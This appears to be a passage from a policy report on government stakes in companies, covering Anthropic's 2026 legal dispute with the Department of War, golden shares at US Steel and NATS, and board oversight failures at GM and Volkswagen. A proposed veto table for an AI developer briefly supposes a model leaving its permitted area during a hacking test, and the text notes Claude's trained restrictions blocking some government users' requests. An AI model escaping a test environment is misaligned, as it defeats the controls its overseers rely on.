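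The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, refusing in April to suspend it while the case continued. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explains that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing military technology during an active conflict. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one.

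The difference is partly due to the statutes. The law in Lin's case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", a phrase that fits an American supplier more easily.

The judges also emphasized different facts. Lin focused on the contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The Washington majority gave more weight to Anthropic's training of Claude to follow certain values and refuse certain tasks, and noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one such case, which Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

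On free speech, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favours more regulation of AI. Lin answered a similar argument by pointing out that the same limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praised its work. That record is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage and fits better with the narrower concern that the military was coming to depend on a tool with conditions on its use.

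In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors less certain of what could get them excluded. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

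### The export order

In an order unrelated to military contracts, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Michael Aaron Cody explains in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

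A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities in Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasoning behind it (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The department lifted the order on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Cody adds that Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, and argues that the order was hard to sustain while other companies offered similar abilities.

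| Government measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies, February 27 | Blocked by Lin's ruling |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, February 27 | Blocked by Lin's ruling |
| Designation under the military procurement law, March 3 | Struck down on August 27 |
| Designation under the 2018 supply-chain law, March 3 | Upheld on September 25 and in force; rehearing request undecided on November 20 |
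| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Lifted on June 30 |

### Would a government director have settled it?

Hegseth and Michael were customers who wanted a product without conditions. They owed the company no loyalty, whereas a government-appointed director would have owed it loyalty and seen its test results. Their conduct shows what one powerful department wanted and what pressure it would probably have put on such a director, but not how the director would have voted.

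A lone director could have cleared up some misunderstandings. Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could tamper with a model in use. A director with access to the engineers could have learned in February that it couldn't, and Anthropic would gladly have let her pass that on. She could also have asked what the company meant by real-time exceptions and suggested settling them in advance.

But poor communication was probably not the main obstacle. Amodei and Michael had exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months, and by Michael's account they nearly agreed. If Lin is right, Anthropic's public criticism turned a contract negotiation into a blacklisting. A director might have persuaded Amodei to stay quiet, and the two sides might then have signed an agreement in March. But its limits could have been weaker, and the public would have learned much less about the disagreement.

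She could not have removed the limits alone, because on a board of seven, a motion to accept the department's terms would have needed three votes besides hers. She might not even have been able to vote on the decision that mattered most to the government. A government-appointed director has an obvious conflict of interest when the company negotiates with the government, and the usual remedy is to abstain or let a committee of other directors decide. Once Anthropic was preparing to sue, the board would also have had good reason to keep its lawyers' advice from her, which Delaware courts allow when a director's interests are openly opposed to the company's.

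The case for recusal would be weaker under S. 4825, the Sanders bill, but the bill does not rank its goals, so they would not have settled her vote. Keeping the limit on autonomous weapons arguably served public safety, while giving it up served financial solvency by saving billions in revenue.

A golden share would have been a poor tool for removing limits already in the contract, except as leverage. If it had given the government a veto over new share issues, for example, officials could have threatened to delay Anthropic's stock market listing until the company accepted all lawful uses. A golden share could also have protected the limits if it had given a safety agency a veto over any weakening of the usage policy. The agency could then have stopped Anthropic from giving in, provided that the president let it use the veto.

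Giving the government **half the board** seats would have changed much more. Its directors, voting together, could have blocked any resolution backing Amodei's refusal and would have needed only one more vote to overrule him. In a tie, Amodei could have kept the limits if he had the casting vote, as he did in early October.

Government directors might also have prevented the lawsuits. A company's managers can usually sue without a board vote, but few would take the government to court against the wishes of half their directors. Without the San Francisco case, Hegseth's ban on contractors might still be in force, and the government might never have had to retreat from its claim about backdoors. A large government share of board seats could therefore remove one of the few outside checks on the government.

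### One government with several aims

A director told to represent "the government" would have received opposite instructions within four months, since the Defense Department punished Anthropic in February for keeping restrictions and the Commerce Department accused it in June of having too few.

| Part of government | What it wants from an AI company | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military customer | Models that perform any lawful task | The demand for all lawful uses |
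| Cyber defenders | Early access to the strongest models | Talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model in April, while one designation was in force |
| Safety tester and export regulator | Risky models kept from users until safeguards improve | The June export order |
| Shareholder | Revenue and a high share price | No federal stake existed, but the blacklisting threatened billions in revenue |
| Prosecutor | Evidence, and compliance with the law | Trump's threat of criminal consequences |

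Some of these aims are compatible. The cyber defenders and the safety testers both want to see a model early, and a shareholder might welcome a military contract. The prosecutor's aim is the hardest to reconcile with the others. If the Justice Department were considering charges against a company, managers would have to assume that anything they told a federal director might reach prosecutors, and they would probably tell her less, including about failed tests. In this dispute, the department's lawyers defended the blacklisting in court. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to a Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD.

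The choice of appointing agency may matter a great deal in quiet times, when a director from CAISSI might behave differently from one Hegseth picked. But the agencies did not act independently after Trump's post of February 27. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent safety regulator set up by Congress, refused a request to use Claude, citing a strict prohibition. The Treasury, which would hold the shares under S. 4825, announced on March 2 that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Offices of the Commerce Department, CAISSI's parent, removed them in early March.

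Those agencies were only giving up a piece of software, which is easier than changing a vote on a dangerous model. Some also returned. By April, after Lin's first order, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos. Still, a director whom the president could dismiss would have faced the same pressure as the agency heads that weekend, while holding a vote on the company's answer to the Pentagon.

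## Golden shares at US Steel and Britain's air traffic controller

The US government received a golden share in US Steel in June 2025. Less than eight weeks later, an explosion at the company's Clairton coke plant in Pennsylvania killed two workers. The share lets the president veto plant closures, low prices and cuts in investment, but none of its vetoes concerns plant safety. The British government has held a similar share since 2001 in NATS, which runs most of the country's air traffic control, a service whose main purpose is safety.

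### What the US Steel share covers

President Biden blocked the sale of US Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel in January 2025, partly because a global owner might cut American production. President Trump approved it in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement with the government. Joseloff (2025) explains in *Following de novo CFIUS review, U.S. government approves Nippon Steel’s proposed acquisition* that such agreements are common in foreign takeovers, but a golden share is a significant departure.

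The share pays no dividend, and the government cannot sell it. Its power comes from the company's charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the June 2025 version, which lists ten kinds of decision that need the government's written consent.

| Decision that needs consent | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Changing the charter | Changes that the security agreement provides for are exempt |
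| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying promised investments | Depends on the company getting its permits quickly |
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Until June 18, 2027 for Granite City and June 18, 2035 for the others. Temporary idling and events beyond the company's control are exempt |
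| Not following a Treasury and Commerce recommendation on trade actions | None |
| Buying an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers | Material acquisitions only |
| Selling steel cheaply | Applies if the average spot price over six months falls below 85% of a market index |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | Commercial loans from state-related lenders and research aid in Japan are exempt |
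| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until June 18, 2030 |
| Changing where the company gets its raw materials and steel in the US | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers are exempt |

The companies' summary, which Fortune (2025) reported in June, also mentions moving production or jobs out of the United States. The charter does not list this separately, so it may come from the security agreement, which the companies did not release.

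Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the vetoes on social media. The list mentioned safety only as one of the reasons the company could temporarily idle a plant without the government's consent. This exception lets a manager who smells gas shut a unit down without first calling Washington. Permanently closing an unsafe plant would need consent until 2035, unless the exception for events beyond the company's control covered it.

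### Who holds the veto

The charter gives the right to Trump by name. While he is president, he or someone he designates must consent, and at any other time the Treasury and Commerce departments must. Lutnick had described the right as belonging to whoever was president. Techdirt considers it extraordinary to write one politician into a company's charter, and it is rare. But Techdirt overstates the right when it claims that Trump can veto executive pay, because on pay, the list of actions requiring consent covers only cuts to base salaries.

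In November 2025, Trump delegated the consent rights to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, in his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025). In the same letter, he named David Shapiro as the government's director. Shapiro was the Commerce Department lawyer who had pressed Intel to accept a federal stake that August.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the holder of this seat as an independent director whom the government can appoint and remove. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but his appointment lasts as long as he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise, so Trump could remove him from the board directly or by ending his federal job. Paul Christiano, by contrast, could lose his government post and stay on OpenAI's safety committee.

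Lawyers disagree about how new this arrangement is. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global (2025) that the share works much like ordinary security agreements, some of which already require a government-approved director. Joseloff emphasizes enforcement. The government normally has to wait for a company to break an agreement and then seek a penalty, whereas the holder of this share can stop a decision before it takes effect. That would be an advantage for safety if the list of decisions the holder can block included safety decisions.

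### The threat that kept Granite City open

The government has publicly used the share once, without casting a formal veto. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City Works in Illinois that the plant would stop operating in November, though the company planned to keep paying them. Lutnick learned of the plan and called the chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick said he would not allow it and that Trump would use the golden share, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, as summarised by Fortune (2025). The company reversed its decision within days.

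The White House confirmed to Transport Topics that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The company said only that it had wanted to stay flexible and had found a solution. Local politicians and the union had also campaigned against the closure, so the golden share may not have been the only reason for the reversal, but the speed of the reversal suggests that the share mattered a great deal.

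Granite City was an easy case for a veto. The charter named the plant and barred its closure before a set date. The company announced its plan two months in advance, and 800 people had a strong reason to tell their representatives about it. The government had not yet appointed a director, but it didn't need one to find out about the plan.

The share has since affected wage talks. The United Steelworkers union began negotiating new contracts with US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs in July 2026. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg Law, reports that labour experts thought the share gave the union some job protection before the talks started. The share did not address one of the union's main fears, that the company would move work to its non-union plants in the United States. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor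 at Indiana University, called the share a "wild card" in the hands of a president who does not define himself by support for unions. Even the protection of jobs, which was the share's purpose, depends on the exact wording of the list and on who holds the veto.

### The explosion at Clairton

Clairton makes coke, a fuel for blast furnaces, by baking coal in rows of ovens called batteries. The process gives off coke oven gas, which is toxic and highly flammable. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, published its findings in August 2026 in *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works*.

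On August 11, 2025, workers were testing a valve that supplied gas to Battery 13 by closing and reopening it. Residue sometimes stopped such valves from closing fully, so a supervisor had arranged for a contractor to wash this one with high-pressure water. As the valve's two gates closed, they trapped water in the space between them, and the pressure rose until the cast iron broke. About 19 pounds of gas escaped. It exploded 24 seconds after the evacuation order went out by radio.

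The explosion killed Steven Menefee and Timothy Quinn, injured 11 other people and caused an estimated $52.5 million in damage. Both men were in or near control rooms less than 20 feet above the gas pipes, in buildings not designed to withstand a blast. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) said the valve dated from 1953.

The company had several chances to prevent it:

- In 2003, a team reviewing hazards at the plant recommended studying whether the buildings around the batteries were in safe places. Clairton's management rejected the idea because it believed the federal process safety rules did not cover the gas system.
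- In 2010, a similar gas explosion at another Clairton battery injured 20 people. The company's investigation concentrated on how workers had opened a pipe, and it did not look at the location of the buildings.
- In 2013, the federal workplace safety regulator, OSHA, withdrew the 1992 interpretation on which the company relied for its exemption. Clairton's managers, including the one responsible for process safety, did not know this until the investigators told them.
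- For at least three years before the explosion, workers washed valves with pressurised water without a written procedure. Management knew about the practice and endorsed it.
- A month before the explosion, the company found a hairline crack in a cast-iron valve that was leaking gas. That failure led to the maintenance work during which the explosion happened.

### Did the share make any difference to plant safety?

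The golden share probably neither caused the explosion nor could have prevented it. The share was only 54 days old at the time, and most of the failures predated it by years. None of the investigators' 19 findings concerns the government's rights, and they addressed no recommendations to the government as a shareholder.

The government's director had no part in it either. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors on July 30, twelve days before the explosion, and identifies none of them as the government's choice. Trump appointed Shapiro more than three months after the explosion.

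The events that followed are a better test of the share. The company idled Batteries 13 and 14 at the end of August 2025, then announced the restart of one in October and the other in February 2026. In December, the investigators urged the company to study the location of every occupied building at Clairton. It had already decided to move the two batteries' control staff to a building about 100 feet away, which was also not blast-resistant and which it had not evaluated. A worker who was in that building on August 11 said the explosion "blew the windows out".

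Closing Clairton would have required the government's consent, but restarting a damaged battery did not. Shapiro was on the board by the second restart and could have asked whether the new control room was safe. No public record shows whether he did. He is a lawyer who negotiates investments, so he might well have needed an engineer to tell him what to ask.

The investment clause could eventually improve safety, because new equipment is often safer. US Steel has promised to spend $11 billion in the United States by 2028, and it cannot cut or delay the listed projects without the government's consent. *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades to Mon Valley* (Dufalla, 2026) reports plans for the group of plants that includes Clairton, chiefly a new mill in Braddock to replace one that is 87 years old. But the clause protects the projects that the negotiators chose in 2025, so the company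 would have to ask the government before delaying one of them to pay for blast-resistant control rooms.

Outside regulators continued to scrutinise US Steel. OSHA cited the company, which is contesting the citations, for breaking the process safety rules. The investigators criticised the company's safety management at length and told Nippon Steel's American subsidiary to audit its plants regularly, even though the administration had proposed abolishing their agency in its 2026 budget. A golden share without dividends gives the government no direct profit to protect, so the conflict between its roles as owner and regulator is political here. An administration that has promised to keep a plant open would be embarrassed if its own regulator shut it.

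### Relief from emission rules

In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed until 2027 several deadlines in a 2024 rule on toxic emissions from coke ovens. On November 21, Trump exempted 11 coke plants, including Clairton, from the rule's requirements for two more years, citing national security.

He had appointed Shapiro the day before. No public evidence connects the exemption with the government's rights at US Steel, though the timing looks suspicious. The exemption also covered plants of competitors such as Cleveland-Cliffs, in which the government has no golden share. A simpler explanation is that the share and the exemption both came from a policy of protecting American steelmaking. The exemption had no apparent connection with the explosion, since the rule dealt with air pollution, not valve pressure or the location of control rooms.

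### NATS and a separate regulator

Until 2001, NATS belonged to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), so Britain's aviation safety regulator owned the organisation it regulated. The government separated them that year and sold 46% of NATS to a group of seven airlines. Staff received 5%, and the government kept 49%. When the September 11 attacks cut transatlantic traffic and left NATS short of money, the government and the airport operator BAA each put in £65 million.

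The transport secretary also holds a special share. It protects the company's constitution and control of its licensed air traffic business, but gives ministers no say in daily operations. The government can appoint three directors, known as partnership directors, who have much broader access than a veto holder but are a minority on the board.

The Transport Act 2000 requires ministers and the CAA to put maintaining a high standard of safety ahead of efficiency, cost and the interests of airlines when they carry out their duties under its air traffic provisions. S. 4825 sets no such priority. The Act's priority applies to official functions and does not make the partnership directors safety regulators.

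The CAA is separate from NATS but not completely separate from the government, which is NATS's largest shareholder. The transport secretary appoints the CAA's chair and is also responsible for the government's stake in NATS. A minister who wanted a dividend could in theory pressure the CAA, which also limits what NATS may charge airlines. The CAA still has its own staff and legal powers and publishes its own decisions, none of which depends on what a partnership director chooses to pass on.

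### What the British safety record can show

Critics of the sale feared that private shareholders would save money in ways that made flying less safe. No two airliners collided in the air over Britain in the decades immediately before the 2001 sale, and none have since, although traffic grew from about 2 million flights a year to about 2.5 million before the pandemic.

The absence of collisions is reassuring, but it does not isolate the effect of the ownership from other factors. NATS has handled roughly 50 million flights since the sale without a collision. By a standard calculation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is therefore about 3 divided by 50 million, or one collision in 17 million flights. The risk could have doubled or halved in 2001, and nobody could tell from the number of collisions.

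Near misses are more common than accidents and so more informative, but pilots and controllers are more willing to report them in some periods than in others. European rules also required large airliners to carry automatic collision-avoidance equipment from 2000, a year before the sale, so even a sharp fall in near misses afterwards would not be good evidence that the special share improved safety. The safety record does count against the prediction that part-privatisation would quickly make flying dangerous.

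### The flight plan that stopped the system

On August 28, 2023, a public holiday, NATS's flight plan processing system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two navigation points on the route, Deauville in France and Devils Lake in North Dakota, had the same three-letter code, DVL. The software confused them, failed to identify where the aircraft would leave British airspace, and shut itself down. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

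Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, which was far slower, so NATS cut the number of flights it accepted. The on-call engineer was at home and took about an hour and a half to reach the site after a remote fix failed. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer for more than four hours. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. The CAA commissioned an independent review, chaired by Jeff Halliwell, whose final report in November 2024 made 34 recommendations.

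The special share was irrelevant to all of this, because companies don't consult shareholders about whether their software can handle two places with the same code or whether an engineer should be on site on a public holiday. The partnership directors could have asked how long NATS would take to recover if the main system and its backup failed together. They had good reason to ask, since a hidden software fault from the 1990s had disrupted flights in December 2014. Even so, questions prompted by that failure might not have uncovered a different problem.

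Aircraft in flight stayed safe in 2023 because the software stopped when it could not reliably process the data, and NATS then reduced traffic to a level that people could manage. The software stopped without needing anyone's approval. This protected passengers much better than a veto could have, but many flights were cancelled.

A minister with three directors on a company's board may still have to ask for an explanation after something goes wrong. In July 2025, a radar fault at NATS lasted about 20 minutes and led to more than 150 flight cancellations. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, called in NATS's chief executive to explain it, which a minister could also have done with a company in which the state owned no shares.

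### Why vetoes miss so many accidents

A veto works when a company has to ask for permission. Closing Granite City was a single decision with a date, so it could be vetoed. Most of the decisions that led to the Clairton explosion were to carry on as before, such as letting workers keep sitting above gas pipes, and none of them came up for approval outside the plant.

A longer list would solve only part of the problem. Even if the charter had required consent for any dangerous maintenance work without a written procedure, the supervisor who arranged the washing would not have asked for it, because he apparently did not think of the work as dangerous in that way. The rule would have worked only if someone at the plant had recognised the hazard and reported it, which is closer to a resident inspector's job than a shareholder's.

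The US Steel charter contains one way around this limit. It bars the company from failing to follow the Treasury and Commerce departments' recommendations on trade actions. Because inaction breaches that clause, the government has something close to a power to issue orders. A similar clause for safety could forbid a company to ignore a recommendation from a named safety agency. At Clairton, such a clause could have made the siting study compulsory once the agency recommended one, though the agency would still have had to know about the buildings.

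### A veto list for an AI developer

A veto over public releases would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, so a useful list would have to name earlier decisions, including those to continue a test.

| Decision to list | When consent would be needed | Why a release veto is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Before the run passes a stated amount of computing power | Some dangerous abilities may appear during training |
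| Restarting after an incident | Before training or testing resumes | At US Steel, closing a plant needs consent but restarting a damaged unit does not |
| Using a new model inside the company | Before staff or automated agents get general access | Internal use can begin months before release |
| Testing hacking abilities with a route to the internet | Before the test, and again if the model leaves its permitted area | The harm can happen during the test |
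| Releasing a model or handing its weights to someone else | Before either step | Handing over the weights may never count as a release |
| Weakening the safety policy or the safety committee | Before the change takes effect | A weaker policy may allow a later release without review |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. US Steel's charter voids any listed act taken without the golden shareholder's consent. A court can often unwind a merger or the sale of a plant, but no court can retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. An AI developer would therefore have to send the shareholder notice and test results well before a release, to allow time to read the results and object.

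Changes to safety policy would be hard to include in a list of actions that need the golden shareholder's consent. Anthropic revises its policy so often that, if every edit needed consent, the shareholder might soon approve edits without reading them. If only changes that weakened the policy needed consent, the company would have to decide which changes those were. Anthropic might not have classed dropping its promise to pause as a weakening, given its reasons for doing so. An outside safety agency could classify the changes instead.

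Copying the US Steel list would be worse than having no list, because it requires the company to get government consent before postponing investments or idling plants. An AI developer under similar terms might need consent to halt a planned training run or close a data centre more than temporarily. A golden share written to protect jobs and national strength could also have made Anthropic's November pause on releases harder.

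Even a careful list could fail if the wrong official holds the rights. Kimmitt, who now exercises the rights at US Steel, runs the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports. If his office held a veto over AI releases, the official deciding whether to hold back an American model would also be responsible for helping American companies sell abroad.

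## Government-chosen directors at General Motors and Volkswagen

A director can ask about matters outside any veto list, but only if she has some sign that something is wrong. Directors chosen by governments sat on the boards of General Motors and Volkswagen while GM left a deadly ignition switch in its cars and Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. GM's board learned of the switch in February 2014, two months after the US Treasury had sold its last shares. The premier of Lower Saxony, who sat on Volkswagen's supervisory board, says he learned of the cheating from the television news.

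### A majority owner that stayed out

GM went bankrupt in June 2009, and in July a new company bought most of its business with government money. The Treasury received 60.8% of the new GM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*. A health fund for retired autoworkers, the governments of Canada and Ontario, and the old company's bondholders shared the rest.

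The Treasury selected four new GM directors that summer, and Canada selected a fifth, according to Motor Authority's *GM gets 5 new board members appointed by U.S., Canadian governments*. The Treasury's four were Daniel Akerson, David Bonderman, Robert Krebs and Patricia Russo. They came from private equity, railways and telecommunications, and none was a government official.

The administration deliberately limited its role at General Motors. It had published principles for its shareholdings, which officials explained in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the General Motors Restructuring* (2009). The government would sell its shares as soon as it could, vote only on directors and major transactions, and stay out of daily management. No government employee would serve on the board. The principles did not require the directors to report to the Treasury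 and included no instructions about safety.

This restraint made sense because members of Congress would otherwise have lobbied the president over every plant and dealership, and some customers disliked the idea of buying a car from the government. But the Treasury did step in where its money was concerned. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in The Truth About Cars' *The Invisible Hand Of The United States Treasury* (2010), the Treasury made important decisions about the speed and size of GM's share offering that November, and about the bankers' fees.

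Michigan Public's *GM can't tell U.S. Treasury when to sell its stock, says top exec* (2011) reports that the Treasury's stake was down to 26% by June 2011. The Treasury sold its last shares on December 9, 2013. Akerson had become chief executive in September 2010, so a man the Treasury had picked ran the company for the next three years.

### What GM's engineers and lawyers knew

In 2014 GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken so long to recall the cars. His team interviewed more than 230 people. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), he explained that a single engineer had approved a switch that fell far below GM's specification. The key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and cut power steering and power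 brakes.

Engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production but did not consider them a safety issue. As late as 2005, those investigating the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected models, did not understand that the airbags would also stop working. So they debated whether a repair was worth its cost, as they might have done for a minor defect.

In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stiffer version but kept the old part number. Later investigators could not work out why newer Cobalts failed so much less often. When GM's safety engineers asked him, he said he had never changed the switch.

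People outside GM worked out much sooner why the airbags had failed. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how an investigator named Young found GM's bulletin to dealers about the ignition switch while looking into a fatal crash. He concluded that the switch had slipped into the accessory position and disabled the airbags. GM had an electronic copy of his report in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

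From 2010, GM's law firms also sent warnings. The table follows the account in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), a Delaware ruling on a shareholders' lawsuit against the directors. Because the judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, he took the shareholders' version of the facts as true. Punitive damages are extra sums that a court awards to punish a company.

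| Date | Warning | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2010 | A law firm wrote that unexplained airbag failures in Cobalts could lead to punitive damages | A weekly committee in the legal department |
| July 2011 | The same firm repeated the warning after another crash | Low-level investigators |
| April 2012 | A second firm linked the airbag failures to the ignition switch | The legal department |
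| April 2013 | An expert working for a crash victim's family found that GM had changed the switch in 2006 | Lawyers and engineers |
| May 2013 | The first firm wrote that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous | The legal department, which settled the case for $5 million |

The department could pay up to $5 million without approval from GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin. He testified that he did not hear of the defect until February 2014.

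### Why the board did not hear

Three of the Treasury's four choices, Bonderman, Krebs and Russo, sat on the committee best placed to catch the problem. GM's board created its Finance and Risk Committee in August 2010 and told it to check that information about risks moved promptly up the company. That October, at about the time of the first legal warning, the committee heard in a presentation that GM had lacked "a consistent and structured approach" to managing important risks. The board appointed a chief risk officer, but a year later it gave his duties to the general auditor. In August 2012 the board abolished the committee and passed its work to the audit committee.

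The directors received some information about the quality of GM's cars. They read summaries of customers' complaint letters, warranty costs and satisfaction surveys, and the company's list of its top 25 risks included a product fault serious enough to force a large recall. But their litigation reports did not mention ignition switches or airbags. Valukas found that no board committee was responsible for all vehicle safety issues, and that GM had no rule requiring staff to report a serious defect to the board.

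Managers often have reasons to keep bad news from directors. At GM, though, the warnings seem to have stopped several levels below the top, so a director who questioned the chief executive might have received an honest answer but learned nothing useful.

The board's ignorance is fairly well established. The shareholders who sued had obtained board papers and had every reason to show that the directors knew, but they argued instead that the directors had no system for finding out. Valukas also found that the board knew nothing, though his finding deserves some suspicion because the board was paying him. In *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety accused him of leaving out evidence that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect, and called his report in effect a defence against criminal charges.

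Under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they set up no reporting system or consciously ignored the failures of the one they had. Vice Chancellor Glasscock found that GM had a system, however bureaucratic, and dismissed the shareholder suit against its directors. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2016 (*In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*). A government-chosen director has the same protection and therefore little legal reason to look for problems.

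GM decided on the recall on January 31, 2014. It covered about 619,000 cars at first and about 2.2 million by the end of March. GM initially acknowledged 13 deaths. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims and 229 injury claims. Because the crashes were spread over a decade, many happened before the Treasury owned any of the company.

The recall came less than eight weeks after the Treasury's exit. The shareholders' *Appellants' Opening Brief* (2015) says that GM ordered 500,000 replacement switches 51 days before it notified the regulator, which would be about a week after the Treasury left. No public evidence shows that anyone delayed the recall for the Treasury's sake, although the timing might suggest it. The investigation had already made little progress for years.

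### A lenient regulator or a weak one?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, first missed the defect before the government owned any of GM. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) reports that in June 2007 GM gave the agency a state trooper's report that identified the switch as a possible cause of an airbag failure. Two employees reviewed the trooper's report without noting the connection. That November, the agency considered investigating the airbags, decided against it and kept no record of its reasons. A senior official asked staff to gather more information, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over the task.

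NHTSA looked at the crashes again in 2010, while the Treasury was the main shareholder, and again decided that it lacked the data for a formal investigation. That year it gave a similar answer to Congressman Barney Frank, who had asked about the crashes for a constituent. The Fiscal Times' *Did the Obama White House Protect GM?* (2014), an opinion column, contrasts this with the agency's tough treatment of Toyota at the time.

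A Chevrolet Volt, GM's plug-in hybrid, caught fire three weeks after a government crash test in 2011, and NHTSA did not tell the public for months. Republicans in Congress then made a similar accusation, asking whether the agency had kept quiet to protect the government's investment in GM (Kane 2012).

The evidence for special leniency is thin. NHTSA made much the same decision about the Cobalt in 2010, when the government was a GM shareholder, as it had in 2007, before the government held any shares. It was also passive towards companies in which the government held no stake. The inspector general found that NHTSA took nearly ten years to act against a maker of recreational vehicles that had failed to report deaths and injuries, and that the agency had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records. NHTSA did press GM at times. In July 2013, while the Treasury was still a shareholder,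 an agency official complained to GM that it was slower to communicate and act than some of its competitors.

Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee had a political motive to find favouritism, but their *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) blamed poor information sharing, weak accountability and a failure to understand how modern airbags worked. Brookings' *Capture by Main Street* suggests that carmakers in general had gained too much influence over NHTSA, which would also explain the agency's leniency without any Treasury involvement.

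None of this rules out leniency, because a lenient agency and an incompetent one would both have taken no action on the Cobalt. Researchers do not appear to have tested the question statistically. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) describes a data set of all NHTSA's defect investigations. Researchers could combine it with the agency's complaint records to test whether complaints about GM became less likely to start an investigation after July 2009, relative to complaints about Ford, and whether the difference disappeared after December 2013. Chrysler, in which the Treasury held shares until 2011, would provide a second case.

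### Lower Saxony's fifth of Volkswagen

Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen has its headquarters, controls a fifth of the company's votes. Two state ministers sit on the twenty-member supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers but does not run the company. In 2015 they were the premier, Stephan Weil, and the economics minister, Olaf Lies. Unlike the directors the Treasury chose for GM, they were serving politicians accountable to a parliament and to voters.

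A special law from 1960 gives Lower Saxony more power over Volkswagen than its shares normally would. Most large German companies need a 75% majority for major shareholder decisions, but Volkswagen needs more than 80%, so the state can block them alone. Building or moving a factory also requires approval from two-thirds of the supervisory board, half of whose members represent employees. The European Court of Justice struck down parts of the law in 2007 but accepted the revised version in 2013. Like the golden share in US Steel, these rights mainly concern plants and control of the company, and they give the state no special say over engine software.

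Volkswagen used that software to commit the fraud. It detected when a diesel car was being tested in a laboratory and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, published road measurements in 2014 that did not match the laboratory results. Volkswagen discussed the discrepancy with American regulators for more than a year before admitting the cheating to them on September 3, 2015. The regulators told the public on September 18. Volkswagen did not formally notify investors until September 22, when it estimated that about 11 million cars had the software and set aside €6.5 billion.

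### What the premier knew

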